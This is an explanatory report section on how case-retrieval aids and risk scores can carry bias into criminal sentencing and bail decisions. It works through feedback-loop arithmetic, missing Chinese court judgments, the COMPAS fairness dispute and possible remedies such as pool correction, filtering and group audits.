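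### From old sentences to new ones

Suppose past robbery sentences averaged 48 months for men and 42 for women, and that judges have since changed their views, so that on their own they would now differ by only two months. The software matches on gender, so a judge sentencing a man sees mostly men's sentences. If judges give the aid a weight of w, the gap in the new sentences is:

new gap = (1 − w) × judges' own gap + w × gap in the case pool

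With w = 0.5, the new gap is half of 2 plus half of 6, or 4 months. If the new sentences then replace the case pool, the gap falls to 3 months in the next round and 2.5 months in the one after.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the original pool | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After one round | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 2.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 6 |
| After three rounds | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6 |
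| Share of the spread between judges that remains | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The gap moves toward the judges' own two months unless they copy the aid completely, in which case it stays at six. The last row, which assumes that all judges see the same figure for the same case, shows that giving the aid more weight makes judges more consistent but also slows the correction of old bias. A weight of 0.8 removes four-fifths of the disagreement between judges, but half of the outdated four months remains after three rounds.

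Real pools change more slowly than this one. JSIN, for instance, uses the last five years of sentences. With a five-year pool and w = 0.5, the first year's new sentences lower the gap in the pool from 6 months to only 5.6 months, and the gap in the second year's sentences is still 3.8 months. The model also holds judges' own views fixed. If judges come to believe, after years of reading skewed lists, that men deserve six months more, the gap may never fall to two months.

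But the loop depends on the software showing judges different sentences for male and female defendants. If it ignores gender, and the pool contains equal numbers of both, every judge sees an average of about 45 months. With w = 0.5, the judges' own gap shrinks from two months to one. A list drawn from biased sentences can therefore reduce bias, as long as nothing in the similarity measure sorts defendants by group. Malaysia's tool does not meet this condition, because it explicitly takes nationality and marital status as inputs.

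Neural encoders can introduce gender bias without anyone noticing. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports that the gendered form of a short query affected which results the encoders ranked highly. Larger models were not reliably fairer. Longer text generally made the rankings more stable, but it strengthened one model's bias toward masculine results. These tests concerned hiring, not criminal cases, but legal retrieval uses the same kind of software, so a defendant's gender may also affect the results a court's system returns.

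### An experiment with gender-skewed lists

Only one experiment seems to have tested whether a biased list of similar cases would change sentences. In *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) asked 72 people with training in criminal law to sentence the defendants in three cases, one each of injury, arson and embezzlement. Everyone read the same six similar cases for each crime, but the researchers varied the genders of the defendants in those similar cases. In the most skewed lists, the three lightest sentences all went to one gender and the three heaviest to the other.

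The skew had no significant effect on the sentences. For the embezzlement, the averages went in the opposite direction to the skew. Participants whose lists favoured men gave male defendants an average of 128 months, compared with 122 from those with balanced lists and 116 from those whose lists were harsh on men.

The groups in Zhang and colleagues' study, of only 11 to 13 people each, were too small to support the conclusion that developers needn't worry about gender bias in the results. Given how much individual sentences varied in the arson case, the test could reliably detect only a difference of roughly eight months or more between two groups, which is a fifth of the average sentence. The 13% gender gap in real sentences is smaller than that.

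The result fits the idea that readers respond more to the general level of the sentences in a list than to who got which sentence. All 72 participants saw the same six numbers for each crime. When Wang and colleagues changed the numbers, readers gave different sentences.

The participants also couldn't identify what was wrong with a skewed list. Those who saw one were less confident that the cases were free of gender bias, but participants suspected bias by age and region about as often as bias by gender, although the researchers hadn't skewed the lists by age or region. A court therefore can't count on judges to notice a skew and discount it.

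### Judgments missing from the pool

A pool can also mislead because of the cases it leaves out. China's public website of judgments is the usual source for retrieval research there, and it has large gaps. For *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) searched it in August 2020 and again in July 2021, and found that the number of available criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 had fallen by 633,153, or 9%.

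The losses were concentrated in particular crimes. The team's archive held 23,044 judgments from 2015 for "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a broad public-order offence, and 4,152 for extortion. By July 2021 the website had no judgments for either crime. Liebman and colleagues think that a few sensitive cases led officials to remove whole categories, although most of the cases were routine. A retrieval system that relied on the website would have had to answer an extortion query with cases of a related crime, such as robbery, which can carry a quite different sentence.

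Many other judgments were never published. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe a way to count them using the serial numbers courts give to cases. If a court has published 100 judgments and the highest number among them is 495, it probably heard about 499 cases and published a fifth of them. By this method, courts published about 68% of their criminal cases from 2013 to 2018. Courts in many coastal provinces published a larger share than those in the west, and the share in Xinjiang and Tibet was often much lower.

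The share of criminal judgments published on the website then fell from about 76% in 2018 to 8% in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that the number of rulings of all kinds published each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5.1 million in 2023. Wu and Yang report a partial recovery since 2024.

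Missing judgments distort a list only if they differ from the published ones. Suppose coastal and western courts each decide 100 robberies, with average sentences of 36 and 48 months, and the coastal courts publish 80 of them while the western courts publish 40. The true average is 42 months, but the average in the published pool is 40. Nobody knows whether the real gaps raise or lower the average, because finding out would require the missing sentences. If the same courts keep withholding the same kinds of case, the distortion persists. The feedback loop lets new decisions correct old ones, but unpublished judgments cannot do this because they never enter the pool.

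Chinese courts also have an internal database that only their staff can use. It may give judges a more complete set of past cases than outsiders can see, but defence lawyers and researchers can't check it for bias.

### Arrests as a record of policing

Risk scores do not use past sentences, but most depend on arrests. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group but only a third of those in the second. The recorded rearrest rates are then 15% and 10%. A score that predicts rearrest accurately will rate the first group as 50% riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

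The usual tests can't detect this error because they compare the score with the same arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. This is reassuring about how well the tools predict arrests, but it is little evidence of how well they predict crimes. Arrests and crimes could differ considerably, since police in the United States cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova (2017) cites in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

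Past policing also affects risk scores through their inputs. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points in the score Kentucky used when its 2011 bail law took effect. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 of a possible 24 points. Someone with 7 points from other factors would move from moderate to high risk, and lose the recommendation for release without money bail, because of an earlier arrest that might never lead to a conviction. The score also added 2 points for people without a verified local address for the past year and 1 for those without a verified means of support, so it counted some effects of poverty directly.

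Leaving race out of the formula doesn't solve the problem, because Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, and most scores add points for youth. Leaving gender out can do harm, because a formula that treats women like men may overstate women's risk.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The argument about racial bias in risk scores became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white reoffenders to have been labelled low-risk.

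COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that people labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Anthony Flores and two colleagues separately found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same risk for Black and white defendants.

Chouldechova showed that both sides' figures could be right, and that they had to conflict. Her result needs four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. The precision, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders who had the label, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who had it. Then:

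FPR = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. For example, a tool could have a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
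| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 17% |

The tool is equally precise for both groups, which was Northpointe's standard of fairness, but people who will stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk if they are in the first group than if they are in the second. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, no imperfect tool could have had equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the two groups.

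The difference in base rates does not fully explain COMPAS's errors, however. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, gender, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

One way to equalise the false positive rates is to label fewer people in the first group as high risk. In the example, lowering that group's rate to 17% while keeping the same precision means identifying only 26% of its reoffenders instead of 60%. Chouldechova found that with the same change, COMPAS would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better to let precision differ, which a court can do by setting a different cutoff for each group. But then two people with the same score could get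 different labels because of their race, and American courts would probably object.

Equal precision seems the more useful property for a judge who wants to know what a label means, as long as the base rates reflect actual reoffending. If they reflect policing instead, the identity implies that unequal policing leads to unequal false positive rates. The two groups with rearrest rates of 15% and 10% reoffended equally often, but a tool with a precision of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.5 for both would have false positive rates of 21% and 13%. Chouldechova accepts that tests like hers may mislead if police catch the two groups' offenders at different rates.

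### What judges do with the same score

An unbiased score can still widen disparities if judges react to it differently for different defendants. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a case. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively affluent or relatively poor and whether the judge saw a risk assessment, the content of which was always the same.

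The risk assessment made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty makes a person seem less to blame for the crime but more likely to commit another, so a judge who starts thinking about risk stops treating poverty as a reason for mercy. In Green and Chen's study, laypeople also gave risk more weight after seeing scores. Skeem and colleagues' finding is more relevant to courts than most because the participants were judges, but they were sentencing a defendant on paper, and the researchers had not predicted that the assessment's effect would depend on the defendant's wealth. Nobody appears to have run the same test with a list of similar cases.

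Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that, in real decisions in Kentucky, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points after the 2011 law. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. (Release without money bail rose by more, probably because many defendants had already been paying to get out.) The law's effect on racial disparities therefore depended heavily on which defendants the judges chose to treat leniently.

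Judges using risk scores seem to have favored white defendants. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to override the tool's recommendation for moderate-risk defendants when the defendant was Black. Pruss concludes that the tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, and notes that judges in Virginia also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

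Geography could produce part of such a result even if every judge were impartial. Suppose a rural court hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants and raises its release rate by 20 points, while a city court hears 500 of each and raises its rate by five points. The overall release rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants, although each court treated both groups the same. The remedy would be to persuade the city's judges to use the recommendations rather than to change the score.

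Other studies have found less effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affect racial disparities, though few of the studies were good. In the Dane County trial, the results did not differ by race or gender, but the scores changed few decisions there, so they could do little to change disparities in either direction.

### Remedies

For retrieval, the easiest remedy is to remove gender, nationality and similar traits from the similarity measure. A court can also correct the sentences in the pool of past cases. *Identifying biases in legal data* (Sargent and Weber, 2021) describes a way to estimate the correction and tries it on criminal data from Cook County. The method fits one model to what a typical judge does and another to what a judge would do under a chosen definition of fairness, then compares the two for each group.

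Correcting the pool reverses the effect of giving the aid more weight. If the court replaces the averages of 48 and 42 months with 45 for both, the gap in new sentences is one month at w = 0.5 and 0.4 months at w = 0.8, so judges who rely more on the aid remove the bias faster. But someone has to decide how much of the six-month gap was unjustified, and whether the common figure should be 42, 45 or 48. A judge who opens the cases will also find that the adjusted figures differ from the sentences the courts imposed.

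Filtering changes which cases appear but not the sentences in them. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that sets a limit on bias and then picks the most relevant results within it. It kept political bias within the limit for most of the language models tested. In a court, the list would contain somewhat less similar cases, which weakens the main reason for showing one. The designers would also have to choose what counts as balanced. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) distinguishes between giving every group an equal chance to appear and giving each a share that reflects how relevant its items are. If one robber in ten is a woman, equal shares would fill half of Ellis's list with women's cases, which make up a tenth of the pool.

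Correction and filtering cannot restore judgments that courts never published, but a court can at least show what share of its known cases the pool contains, broken down by crime and region.

For risk scores, the most direct remedy is to predict something that depends less on policing, such as missed court dates. Replacing rearrest with reconviction, as Pennsylvania did, helps if police arrest more innocent people in one group than in the other, but it does not help if police detect a larger share of one group's crimes. If 60% of arrests lead to a conviction in both groups, the rates of 15% and 10% become 9% and 6%, and the first group still looks 50% riskier.

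Both designs need audits by group. For a score, that means publishing the precision and both error rates for each group, so that people can see the trade-off and argue about it. For retrieval, an auditor can change only the defendant's gender in a query and check whether the list changes, which requires no data on outcomes. Neither audit would have detected the disparities in Kentucky or in the experiment with 340 judges, because they arose after the tool had produced its output. A court also has to compare the gap between groups in decisions made with and without the aid, ideally by showing the aid in a random share of cases. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference in the aid's effect between them requires about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size, so the 1,891 cases from Dane County may well have been too few to detect one.
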